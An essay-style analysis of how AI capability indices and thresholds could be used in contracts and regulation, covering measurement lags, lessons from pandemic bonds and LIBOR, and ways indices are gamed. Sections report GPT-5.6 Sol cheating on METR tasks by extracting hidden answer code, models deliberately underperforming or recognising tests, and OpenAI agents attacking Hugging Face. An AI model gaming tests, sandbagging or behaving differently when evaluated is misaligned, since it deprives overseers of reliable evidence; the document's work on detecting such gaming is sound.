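METR's original chart showed the length of tasks that leading models can complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, a six-month-old figure is too low by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. If the best published time horizon is 12 hours and is six months old, the best model's time horizon would now be about 34 hours. With a doubling time of seven months, which is closer to the trend since 2019, it would be about 22 hours.

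The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a six-month-old top score is about 7.5 points too low and can be corrected by adding that amount.

These corrections apply to the best model available, which is the relevant one if the bank has to retrain its staff once any model on the market passes 160. The audit clause concerns a single model, which doesn't improve while people review its score. The delay leaves the bank without an audit for months, and by the time the audit starts, the developer may have moved on to a newer model. Anthropic finished three models in about four months, so an audit that began six months after training could examine a model that already had several successors.

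### METR's chart in 2026

METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its chart on 8 May. The delay was five to ten weeks, depending on when in March the evaluation took place, which corresponds to growth in time horizon by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. Part of the delay is deliberate, since METR publishes a time horizon only once the model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in.

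In August, Mythos Preview was still the latest entry in the update log of METR's chart. Anyone using the chart then to judge the best available model relied on a measurement about five months old. If the trend had continued, that measurement was too low by a factor of 2.4. METR also listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a time horizon, and warned readers not to treat its chart as a complete record. If a contract requires a value for every model, the parties would have to pay someone to produce the missing ones.

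On 20 November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. The models kept improving on tasks where a program could check the answer but did worse where success required judgement. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

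The longer tasks came more than six months after METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An administrator with only the old tasks could have tested every model on its release day and still not known how far above 16 hours it scored. The delay therefore includes the time needed to write harder tests, which faster publication does not shorten.

The chart also leaves out models that developers have not released. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see results for some of these models. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), an earlier Anthropic document had put the figure at 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The 95%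 interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between the two figures could be noise. Still, an index of public models would have missed any recent speed-up inside the company.

### What waiting cost in the pandemic bonds

The World Bank faced the same problem with disease. After the 2014 Ebola crisis, it set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which was supposed to get money to poor countries quickly when an outbreak spread. Part of the money came from bonds and similar contracts sold to investors, who would lose some of their capital if an outbreak met preset conditions.

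World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

- at least 250 cases
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank lending
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth in cases, as calculated by an independent firm, AIR Worldwide

AIR calculated growth for each week from that week's data and the following week's, then reported three days later. Covid-19 first met the growth condition on 31 March 2020, but AIR could not confirm this until 16 April.

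| Date | Event | Days since the outbreak began |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Start of the outbreak | 0 |
| 24 March 2020 | The 12-week minimum ends | 84 |
| 31 March | Cases first meet the growth condition | 91 |
| 16 April | AIR confirms that the conditions are met | 107 |
| 27 April | The facility allocates $195.84 million to 64 countries | 118 |
| 15 May | Bondholders' $132.5 million is due | 136 |
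| 30 September | The last of the money has reached the countries | 274 |

According to the World Bank (2020), the poorest countries had 4,653 reported cases when the outbreak met the conditions and 35,195 by 24 April. If the lower count dates from 31 March, cases were doubling about every eight days and would have nearly quadrupled during the 16 days it took to confirm the growth. More testing probably explains some of that rise. Aid specialists harshly criticised the lag, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020).

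But better statistics would have saved only about two weeks, because confirming the data was a small part of the delay. The 12-week minimum ruled out any payment before 24 March, whatever the case numbers were, and distributing the money took up to five months after the allocation.

The strict conditions protected investors from paying for outbreaks that soon faded, which presumably made the insurance cheaper. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the poor countries got $195.84 million, so the insurance was worth having even though it paid late. The facility also had a cash fund that could send money within days of a committee's approval. The fund paid $61.4 million towards two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo. An AI contract could similarly let a named official impose a small precaution quickly, and impose the expensive duty only once the index value is confirmed.

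### Acting on "cannot rule out"

OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. Its internal rules classify a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, limited access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all agentic use of Astra for risky actions.

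OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training. It therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and experts also tried Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Waiting for all this evidence would have delayed the restrictions by 25 days.

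A rule based on "cannot rule out" works much like using the upper end of an uncertainty interval. In the audit contract, such a rule would trigger the duty at a published value of about 156.7 or higher if the standard error is 2 points. A developer whose model's true value is well below 160 can avoid the duty by allowing more testing, which narrows the interval.

The Astra case shows that acting early is practical, but one confirmed alarm can't show how often such alarms are false. OpenAI also judged its own model and chose its own response. Its agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, which gave it a second reason for caution. After that incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August. It restarted the run because the new safeguards were in place, even though it was about to confirm that Astra was dangerous. A provisional duty could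 likewise end once adequate safeguards are in place, or it could end with a test result below the threshold.

### When a provisional duty is worth its cost

A false alarm also costs money. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Users may accept this disruption if the model is dangerous, but a false alarm would disrupt their work without any benefit.

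Suppose a preliminary test gives a 30% chance that a model is above 160 on the index, and confirmation will take eight weeks. Restrictions cost $200,000 a week. If the model is above 160, leaving it unrestricted adds an expected loss of $1 million a week. Restricting it for eight weeks costs $1.6 million, whereas leaving it unrestricted has an expected cost of 0.3 × 8 × $1 million, or $2.4 million. The restrictions are worth imposing whenever the chance is above 20%, or above 40% if they cost $400,000 a week.

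The duty should lapse after those eight weeks unless a full test confirms that it is needed. Each day the developer delays the testing should extend the deadline by a day, because otherwise the developer could wait for the duty to lapse. The bank could also pay part of the developer's costs after a false alarm, so that it doesn't ask for restrictions too readily. Limits on access make a better provisional duty than an expensive audit because they are easier to undo.

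### Forecasts and lower thresholds

A contract could instead use a forecast of the current value, but forecasts of AI progress have been wrong by large amounts. Planned Obsolescence reports that in January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than 40. By early March, when Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, she already thought her forecast was much too low. If the time horizon doubled every four months from then, it would reach about 68 hours by the end of the year.

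Another group had predicted that by the end of the decade models would be able to complete 30-minute tasks without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the group's rough estimate, put Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, although the model had nearly saturated their tests.

Adjusting an old figure for expected progress can also overstate what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI has improved much more slowly on real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data from June to October 2026, in which the length of research tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If a duty concerns real research work, multiplying an old figure by 2.8 could be worse than leaving it alone.

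Forecasts are more useful for preparation. Before Astra, OpenAI planned as though each new model could reach "High", the level below Critical. A developer can similarly book evaluators and set up safeguards before it knows the score, and no one has to prove a forecast in court.

Lowering the threshold builds a forecast of growth into the contract. If the bank must retrain its staff when the best model on the market reaches 160, and the index is six months behind, the parties could set the threshold at 152.5. This works while the index rises by 15 points a year. If growth slows to 5 points a year, the duty will begin when the best model is actually at 155, a year before it reaches 160. Lowering the threshold for the audit clause makes less sense, because the clause would then cover individual models that are actually at 153 and will never reach 160.

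### Testing before release

Earlier testing shortens the delay without guesswork. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025 (METR, 2025) and added the model to its chart on 19 November. But testing shortly before release, as in Hassabis's plan, can still come after months of internal use. If a duty is meant to cover what a developer does with its own models, the administrator should test them when training ends, before staff use them widely. With a notification duty like the EU's, which can begin before a model is finished, the administrator would know when to prepare.

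Developers often keep training a model after the first tests, so an early score can be too low. The contract should require another test after any substantial change. Earlier access can also make results harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. For the audit clause, the administrator could publish only the score, test date and model version, and keep the details for a confidential review if the developer disputes the result.

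### How much accuracy to give up for speed

An administrator shouldn't rush its measurements of how long people take on tasks to publish a month earlier, because errors in those measurements can distort the figure more than a month's delay would. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in these times. A systematic error in them as large as the usual spread between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If time horizons double every four months, that is equivalent to almost five months of delay. A single month's delay changes the figure by a factor of only about 1.2.

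The doubling time was much more reliable than the time horizon, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Parties can therefore estimate the effect of a known delay more confidently than they can measure the time horizon.

The balance also depends on whether the parties can undo the effects of a late decision. If an index sets a fee, they can wait for an accurate value and settle the difference with interest. They can't undo a cyberattack that happened before a model was audited, so a duty meant to prevent one should begin on weaker evidence.

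### Are six-monthly updates enough?

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the threshold every six months so that it rises as models improve and continues to separate the most advanced models from the rest. If each update takes two months to prepare, the threshold will be based on data that is two months old at the start of each cycle and eight months old at the end. If models improve by 15 points a year, the threshold will be 2.5 points behind at the start and 10 points behind at the end, which is half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale.

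Quarterly updates would reduce the largest gap to 6.25 points but make it harder for developers to plan. Changing tests and methods every six months is probably often enough, since changes need notice and checking. Six months is too long to wait for scores, so the administrator should release each model's score as soon as it is ready. Between reviews, the threshold could rise by a formula agreed in advance, such as 1.25 points a month. A threshold that marks a fixed level of danger shouldn't rise, because a model that can attack a power grid is no less dangerous when rival models can too.

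The administrator could also hold an early review whenever the best score has risen by 5 points. At 15 points a year, that would happen every four months. If the whole field sped up by the factor of 1.9 that METR found at Anthropic, it would happen about every two months, and each review would be due almost as soon as the last one ended.

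## How an AI index can be gamed, and how gaming is detected

Prompt testing and a well-chosen threshold don't help if the developer can control the result. Gaming an index means moving it without a matching change in what it should measure. Developers can do this in several ways:

| What changes | What the developer does | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Trains it on the test's questions or close copies | A higher score |
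| The sample | Tests many versions and submits only one | Either |
| The score | Makes the model do worse on the test than it can | A lower score |
| The unit measured | Divides a strong product into models that each stay below the threshold | A lower score |
| The rules | Lobbies for tests and methods that suit it | Either |

### Training on the test

Developers sometimes train on test questions by accident. OpenAI disclosed that several standard tests had got into GPT-4's training data, according to *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco). *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which GPT-4 supplied hidden answers from MMLU questions in 57% of cases.

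Esposito and Zhang write the power of a question to separate the best models as

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, and φ is largest when the two are equal. Exposure, z, runs from 0 for a question that nobody could have prepared for to 1 for one that is fully predictable. At z = 0.6, a question keeps only 40% of its power.

Exposure to a test includes training on similar questions. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues trained a model on data from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes. When they raised the share of this data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test in the same style, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks. Arena, the company that runs the ranking, objected that an AI judge marks ArenaHard, so the result is not evidence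 about human votes. This objection fairly limits the finding, but a ban on training with a test's exact questions would not have prevented the gain on ArenaHard.

### Submitting only the best version

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is mainly about private testing on Chatbot Arena, where a developer could test several versions of a model under anonymous names, see how each did, and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues assembled data on 2 million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 comparisons in early 2025 to find the anonymous models. Meta had 27 shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting Arena's separate ranking for images, and Google had 10.

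Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if all the scores come from identical copies of one model. Suppose a developer submits 27 copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will average about 1,220.

Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI developer Cohere, tried this with two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap and the difference is only noise, but a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Part of that gap may be real, and releasing the better version of a model isn't gaming.

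The size of the effect is in dispute. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, so its simulation doesn't settle the question. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much spread the researchers assume. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. On Arena's scale, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 52% of votes against its rival, while one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%. Even 11 points could push a model past a threshold. Neither side is neutral, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard and Arena sells services to companies it ranks.

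Meta also submitted a special version of Llama 4. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests (Branford and Kraft, *The Benchmark Trap*, 2026).

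Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of withdrawn versions, and to limit private testing to perhaps three versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, still lets developers test several versions, withdraw them and receive the results privately. But it has tightened other rules:

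- A developer that wants a score listed before full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if they differ. This rule was already in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version of the policy.
- A score from anonymous testing stays "preliminary" until the released model has enough new votes. In 2025 Arena had promised such a label only for developers that tested more than ten versions in parallel.
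- Arena keeps a public list of retired models and a public log of changes to its method.

New votes remove most of the luck from the published score, so a contract that uses Arena's ranking should ignore preliminary scores. A developer that wants a low score could instead use private testing to find its worst version, and new votes would not correct the score if that version really is weaker at what Arena measures.

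### Scoring low on purpose

The invented model from the Joint Research Centre's formula had an index value of 1.50, well above the threshold of 0.99. If the developer cuts the model's GPQA-diamond score from 50% to 34%, the calculation becomes

1.95 + 1.11 + 1.38 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 0.97

and the model falls below the threshold. It only has to get about 32 more of the test's 198 questions wrong. If the regulator tests in stages and a score below 40% on GPQA-diamond is enough to end testing, a cut to 39% would do.

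A more careful developer could lower all four scores by slightly more than 5 points. The model would then score about 70% on MMLU-Pro, 45% on GPQA-diamond, 55% on MATH-level-5 and 85% on HumanEval. These scores would not look strange, because they are close to Mistral Large's real results in the study's table.

Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that reputation discourages this, because customers would take low scores as a sign of a weak model. The argument is strongest when a developer weakens the whole model, since customers would notice in daily use, and weaker when only the official score is low, because the developer chooses which results to advertise. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol with a record score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported that METR announced the same day that it could not get a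 reliable time horizon for the model. There is no sign that OpenAI wanted a low time horizon, but the launch shows how easily a company can advertise a different score.

Deterrence also depends on what the duty costs. If the duty is a $2 million audit and the model brings in $50 million of sales, a low official score deters the developer only if the developer expects it to reduce those sales by more than 4%. If the duty costs $20 million, the expected loss has to exceed 40%.

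Besides relying on reputation, Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the methods the developer claims to have used, the regulator's result would count instead of the developer's.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently without instruction from its developer. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. A contract should therefore set out what happens when a score is too low, whether or not anyone intended it.

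### Splitting a model and choosing the rules

If the threshold is 160 and a developer limits its model's capability to 159, it isn't gaming the index, because the score doesn't understate what the model can do. Regulators may welcome the restraint. But a developer could also stay below the threshold by dividing one strong product into several weaker models.

Suppose a developer makes two variants of the invented model. The mathematics variant scores only 60% on HumanEval, and the programming variant scores only 35% on MATH-level-5, with all other scores unchanged. Their index values are 0.90 and 0.92, so the duty applies to neither. Software that sends each question to the right variant would still give customers the performance of a model with an index value of 1.50. To prevent this, a contract should apply the test to the whole product that customers use, including every model it calls.

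Influence over the rules can be harder to spot. Wohnig and colleagues describe two models that can each solve half of all tasks. If a test contains only tasks that model A solves and model B fails, A scores 100% and B scores 0%. They criticise Humanity's Last Exam on similar grounds, because its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, which favoured any model outside the five. If high scores triggered a duty, a developer would benefit from having its model used as a filter, because this would lower the model's score. An administrator should choose questions without seeing the results of models it will measure.

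The administrator's routine decisions can also affect scores. A model's Arena score depends partly on its opponents, and Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. A public record makes such decisions easier to question. For example, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that on 12 October 2026 the company began using an AI judge to decide when an agent's command had failed, because its simpler rules had misclassified some cases.

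### When the model cheats on the test

A model can raise its score by exploiting the test software. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade its work.

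The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Above a 12-hour threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Yes |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considered none of these estimates robust. Based on other test scores and the long-term trend, it believed the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models on software and research tasks. The parties to a contract with a 12-hour threshold would still have needed to know whether the model had crossed it.

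Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants working software, but it can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. In the audit contract, a developer whose model cheats would benefit, because the lower score avoids the audit. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting those runs as successes measures skill at exploiting tests, which matters for cybersecurity but belongs in a separate score.

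A better rule would require the administrator to fix the flaw and rerun the affected tasks. If cheating remains common, the administrator should declare that it has no reliable value to report, rather than publish the estimate its usual rule gives. The contract should also specify the instructions given to the model, because METR believes that their wording can affect how often a model cheats. Someone other than the developer should decide which runs count as cheating, and keep the records so that the developer can dispute the decision.

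### What each detection method catches

Held-out tests are best at exposing a model that was trained on the public questions. Suppose a model gets 90% on 200 public questions and 78% on 200 hidden ones of equal difficulty. The 12-point gap is more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A 5-point gap would be only about one and a half times its standard error, which is weak evidence. Hidden questions can also expose a model that its developer trained to fail the public ones, because it would do better on the hidden set. They don't help if the model underperforms on every test.

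Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that secret questions give more power to whoever controls them. They propose replacing a fixed share of the questions in every round and releasing retired ones for research. The administrator would also publish a digital fingerprint of the questions and answers before the test, so that outsiders could later check that nobody had altered them. Esposito and Zhang also favour secret questions with public procedures.

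Independent reruns catch misreported scores, lucky runs and weak harnesses. But a rerun repeats the original error if the developer supplies the same weakened model or the second tester uses the same faulty tools. Gasser and colleagues compare this to the Hubble telescope, whose flawed mirror passed its checks before launch because the testing instruments were badly calibrated.

The second tester also has to be free to publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says OpenAI's review changed no conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

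Comparing test results with use outside the test can reveal a model that performs differently for customers. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran, and measurements on the road exposed the difference. AI is harder to check this way because its performance in use has no measure as simple as exhaust emissions. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that most tests use self-contained tasks with clear answers, whereas real work depends on other people, who may disagree about whether it was done well. A model can therefore do worse at work than on a test without any gaming. A model that does much better for customers than its test score predicts is more suspicious, though a better harness could also explain the difference.

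Statistical checks look for inconsistent scores. The crude cut to 34% on GPQA-diamond would stand out because, in the Joint Research Centre study's table, five models score within 8 points of the invented model on each of the other three tests and get between 42% and 56% on GPQA-diamond. Lowering every score by 5 points would leave no such inconsistency. A regulator could also count how many models fall just below a threshold. If ten models are within 2 points of it and each is equally likely to be on either side, nine or more will fall below it only about 1% of the time. Such a cluster would be a reason to investigate, but it would not show which developers had cheated or whether some had honestly kept their models weaker.

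A log of all submissions shows how many versions a developer tried and which scores it discarded. This would solve most of the problem Singh and colleagues found, since an administrator that knows a score is the best of 27 can require a new test. But the log covers only tests on the administrator's own system, so a developer with the public questions can still try 100 versions privately and submit one. For important duties, the law could require the developer to record these trials and let inspectors see the records.

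Whistleblowers can explain why a score is low, which is often impossible to tell from the score itself. For example, an engineer may know that a manager asked for a score of 159. Hobbhahn and colleagues mention whistleblower reports as one way to discover training on test questions. But few people may know about such a request, and if the model underperforms without one, nobody will know to report it. Reports can also come too late. LeCun's admission about Llama 4 appeared in January 2026, about nine months after the release. By then, any duty based on the scores would already have begun or been avoided.

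### The case against fixed measures

Gasser and colleagues (2026) doubt that better detection can solve the problem. They argue that AI tests are part of the industry they are supposed to check, because developers organise their work around them. A new test is informative until developers and models adapt to it, and they eventually adapt to its stricter replacement too. They think combining tests into one index makes this worse because a single score hides trade-offs, such as a change that makes an agent safer but its decisions harder to understand.

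They therefore propose that regulators specify a procedure instead of a number. Engineers, independent researchers and the people affected would regularly review what a system does, who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure. Regulators would also use several measures that constrain each other, and study why old tests stopped working before replacing them. Every major test would expire unless someone showed that it still measured what it was meant to measure.

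Developers normally fix a model's parameters before a test, so most of the adaptation happens between tests, when they train the next version. Gasser and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that AI models adapt while evaluators are testing them. A new hidden test can give a useful reading before the next version is trained, provided the model doesn't recognise the test and behave differently. But their broader point is sound. If a law fixes both the test and the threshold for ten years, the test will probably end up measuring how well developers have adapted to it.

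The main reply is that companies can also capture people who use their own judgement. Evaluators in California already worry about being invited back, and a panel that judges each model separately gives developers a new chance to lobby every time. A lenient judgement may also be harder to expose than a suspicious score, because the panel can say that it weighed the evidence differently. Gasser and colleagues recognise the danger and want several evaluators with different incentives. That would help a regulator, but a bank that licenses one model can't arrange such a review for every update.

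A contract could use several measures and still keep fixed thresholds. Suppose the bank's audit becomes due if the model scores above 160 on either of two independent indices, each with a standard error of 2 points. A developer would then have to lower both scores to avoid the audit. With two indices instead of one, the chance of missing a model whose true score is 162 falls from 16% to about 2.5%, but the chance of needlessly auditing a model whose true score is 158 rises from 16% to 29%. The contract could also let a named expert require an audit below the threshold, with written reasons and a right of appeal.

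If a duty to undergo audits ends when the index expires, a developer that wants to avoid audits has a reason to make the index useless by training on its questions or refusing to help renew it. An index can therefore expire safely only if the duty continues on some other basis.

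## What to do when an index has been gamed or is no longer published

Financial regulators had to preserve contractual duties after an index failed. Banks turned out to have manipulated the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Lenders used it to set interest on loans, mortgages and derivatives (contracts whose payments depend on a rate or price). Contracts worth more than $300 trillion referred to LIBOR, and regulators could not let them all lapse, so they spent over a decade repairing the rate and then replacing it.

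### How banks moved LIBOR

Every business day, a panel of banks answered a hypothetical question about the rate at which they could borrow from other banks just before 11 am. According to *The LIBOR Scandal* (2013), the data company Thomson Reuters then calculated LIBOR by discarding the highest and lowest quarter of the answers and averaging the rest, to prevent any single bank from manipulating the result.

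Discarding the four highest and four lowest submissions protected LIBOR less than it seems to. Suppose 16 banks submit 3.01%, 3.02% and so on up to 3.16%. The eight remaining submissions run from 3.05% to 3.12% and average 3.085%. Now suppose the bank at 3.12% submits 3.00% instead. Its submission is discarded, but 3.04% replaces 3.12% in the average, and the rate falls to 3.075%. A company that pays LIBOR on $1 billion saves $100,000 a year, or $25,000 a quarter.

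A plain average of all 16 answers would have fallen by less, to 3.0775%. Trimming only helps against extreme answers. If the bank had submitted 1.00%, the trimmed average would still have been 3.075%, but the plain average would have dropped to about 2.95%. Trimming does little against banks that coordinate their answers. If the bank at 3.11% had submitted 3.00% too, the trimmed average would have been 3.065%.

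Derivatives traders at Barclays asked the colleagues who made the bank's LIBOR submissions to change them. The British regulator found at least 173 such requests about dollar LIBOR made between January 2005 and May 2009 (Mortgage Solutions, 2012). Barclays also tried to influence other banks' submissions, and it lowered its own during the financial crisis because senior managers worried about bad press, according to Out-Law. A high submission would have suggested that other banks did not trust Barclays. The bank's compliance department heard about problems in 2007 and 2008 and failed to deal with them.

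The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012) fined Barclays £59.5 million, reduced from £85 million because the bank settled early. By February 2013, British and American regulators had fined three banks more than $2.6 billion.

### Repair, then replacement

The British government asked Martin Wheatley, a senior regulator, what to do with LIBOR. The Wheatley Review's press notice, *Independent review into LIBOR published*, called the system "broken". Wheatley wanted banks to support their submissions with evidence of real transactions, and he wanted to take LIBOR away from the British Bankers' Association, the banks' trade body. But he recommended keeping the rate, because so many outstanding contracts used it that replacing it would have risked financial instability (Mondaq's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR*). He also proposed dropping LIBOR for some currencies and loan lengths,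 and planning for emergencies (Clifford Chance's *The Wheatley Review on LIBOR*, 2012).

A new administrator took over LIBOR in 2014, but by then banks had largely stopped making the loans it measured. In 2017 Andrew Bailey, who ran the new British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), cited one version of the rate for which the panel banks had made only 15 suitable loans in all of 2016. On other days, even honest banks could only guess the rate. Bailey announced that the FCA would stop persuading or compelling banks to submit rates after 2021. An AI index can also fail without anybody cheating, if its tests saturate and nobody writes harder ones.

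Many old contracts had no workable alternative to LIBOR, so a 2021 law let the FCA declare a critical benchmark unrepresentative, ban most new uses of it, and order its administrator to calculate it differently for existing contracts. The FCA used this power to create "synthetic" LIBOR, a newer rate plus a fixed adjustment. The last synthetic version ended in September 2024, twelve years after the Barclays fine.

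The adjustment mattered because the replacement rates were lower. The main American one, SOFR, measures overnight borrowing against US government bonds, which is safer than lending to a bank without security. The industry took the median difference between LIBOR and SOFR over five years, which for three-month dollar LIBOR was 0.26161 percentage points, and added it to SOFR. On a $1 billion loan, leaving out the adjustment would have saved the borrower about $654,000 a quarter at the lender's expense. Congress passed a law in 2022 that inserted a SOFR-based rate into contracts without a usable fallback and protected people who adopted it from lawsuits.

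### The rules that followed

In July 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions, an association of market regulators, published 19 principles for administrators. Seven subjects in IOSCO's *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013) bear directly on an AI index:

| Subject | What IOSCO expects | A version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The administrator answers for the whole process, even if others collect the data | It also answers for tests that other groups write or run |
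| Conflicts of interest | The administrator discloses conflicts, and staff pay does not depend on the index's level | It discloses its income from each developer |
| Changes of method | Users get notice, reasons and a chance to comment | This includes changes of harness |
| Cessation | A written plan exists, and users have fallbacks in their contracts | The plan covers saturation and loss of access to models |
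| Submitters' conduct | A code covers who may submit, internal checks and records | The code applies to developers that supply models or scores |
| Complaints | People who did not make the disputed decision investigate it | They can see the secret questions |
| Audit | An independent auditor checks that the administrator follows its method | The auditor reruns some of the tests |

IOSCO's principles for financial benchmarks do not cover official inflation figures and are not binding on their own. In *Implementation of the Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013), IOSCO describes them as recommended practices and asks administrators to disclose every year how far they comply.

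Ten months after IOSCO published its principles for financial benchmarks, the widely used WM/Reuters 4 p.m. currency rate still fell well short of them. IOSCO (2014) found that the rate's administrator had no formal oversight body, relied on its parent company's conflicts-of-interest policy, and had no rule for a day without trades. The reviewers checked the administrator's answers only against documents that it supplied. Later that year, regulators fined several banks for trying to manipulate currency benchmarks, including this one. The 4 p.m. rate for major currencies came from actual trades, so basing an index on real transactions doesn't make it safe from manipulation.

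The European Union made similar rules binding in its 2016 Benchmarks Regulation. Administrators must keep the records someone else would need to reproduce a value for at least five years. If the data no longer represent what the benchmark is meant to measure, they must change the data, the contributors or the method within a reasonable time, or stop publishing the benchmark. The law covered so many small indices that the EU narrowed it from January 2026. It now applies mainly to critical benchmarks, significant ones (generally those behind at least €50 billion of financial products), and certain climate and commodity benchmarks.

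A law on AI indices should likewise place fewer requirements on a small research group than on an administrator whose figures bind a whole industry. The amount of money that depends on an index would be a poor way to distinguish them, because a capability index might apply to only five developers and no financial products and still determine whether any of them can release a model.

### Fining Spain and closing Doing Business

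LIBOR's regulators punished the banks and kept the rate going. The EU did much the same with deficit statistics. For years, the Spanish region of Valencia left health spending out of the figures it reported, which made Spain's deficit look smaller. After Spain reported the problem, statisticians corrected the deficit figures, and in July 2015 EU governments fined Spain €18.93 million. Spain challenged the fine at the EU's Court of Justice and lost in 2017.

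Spain's national government received the fine because it answers to the EU for its regions' figures. An AI law could hold a developer responsible in the same way for a subsidiary or contractor that prepares its test submissions. The EU's rules on the size of the fine are also worth copying. The fine starts at 5% of the misreporting's effect on the deficit or debt, is adjusted for factors such as intent and cooperation, and cannot exceed 0.2% of national output. But the fine came more than three years after Spain's disclosure, and a developer could retire several models in that time.

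Fining the measured party would not have fixed the World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The Bank suspended the index in August 2020 after finding irregular changes to its data. Corrections published that December lowered China's 2018 rank from 78th to 85th and raised Azerbaijan's 2020 rank from 34th to 28th. An outside law firm then reported that senior leaders at the Bank had pressured staff over China's data. One of those leaders disputed this. The Bank closed the index in September 2021.

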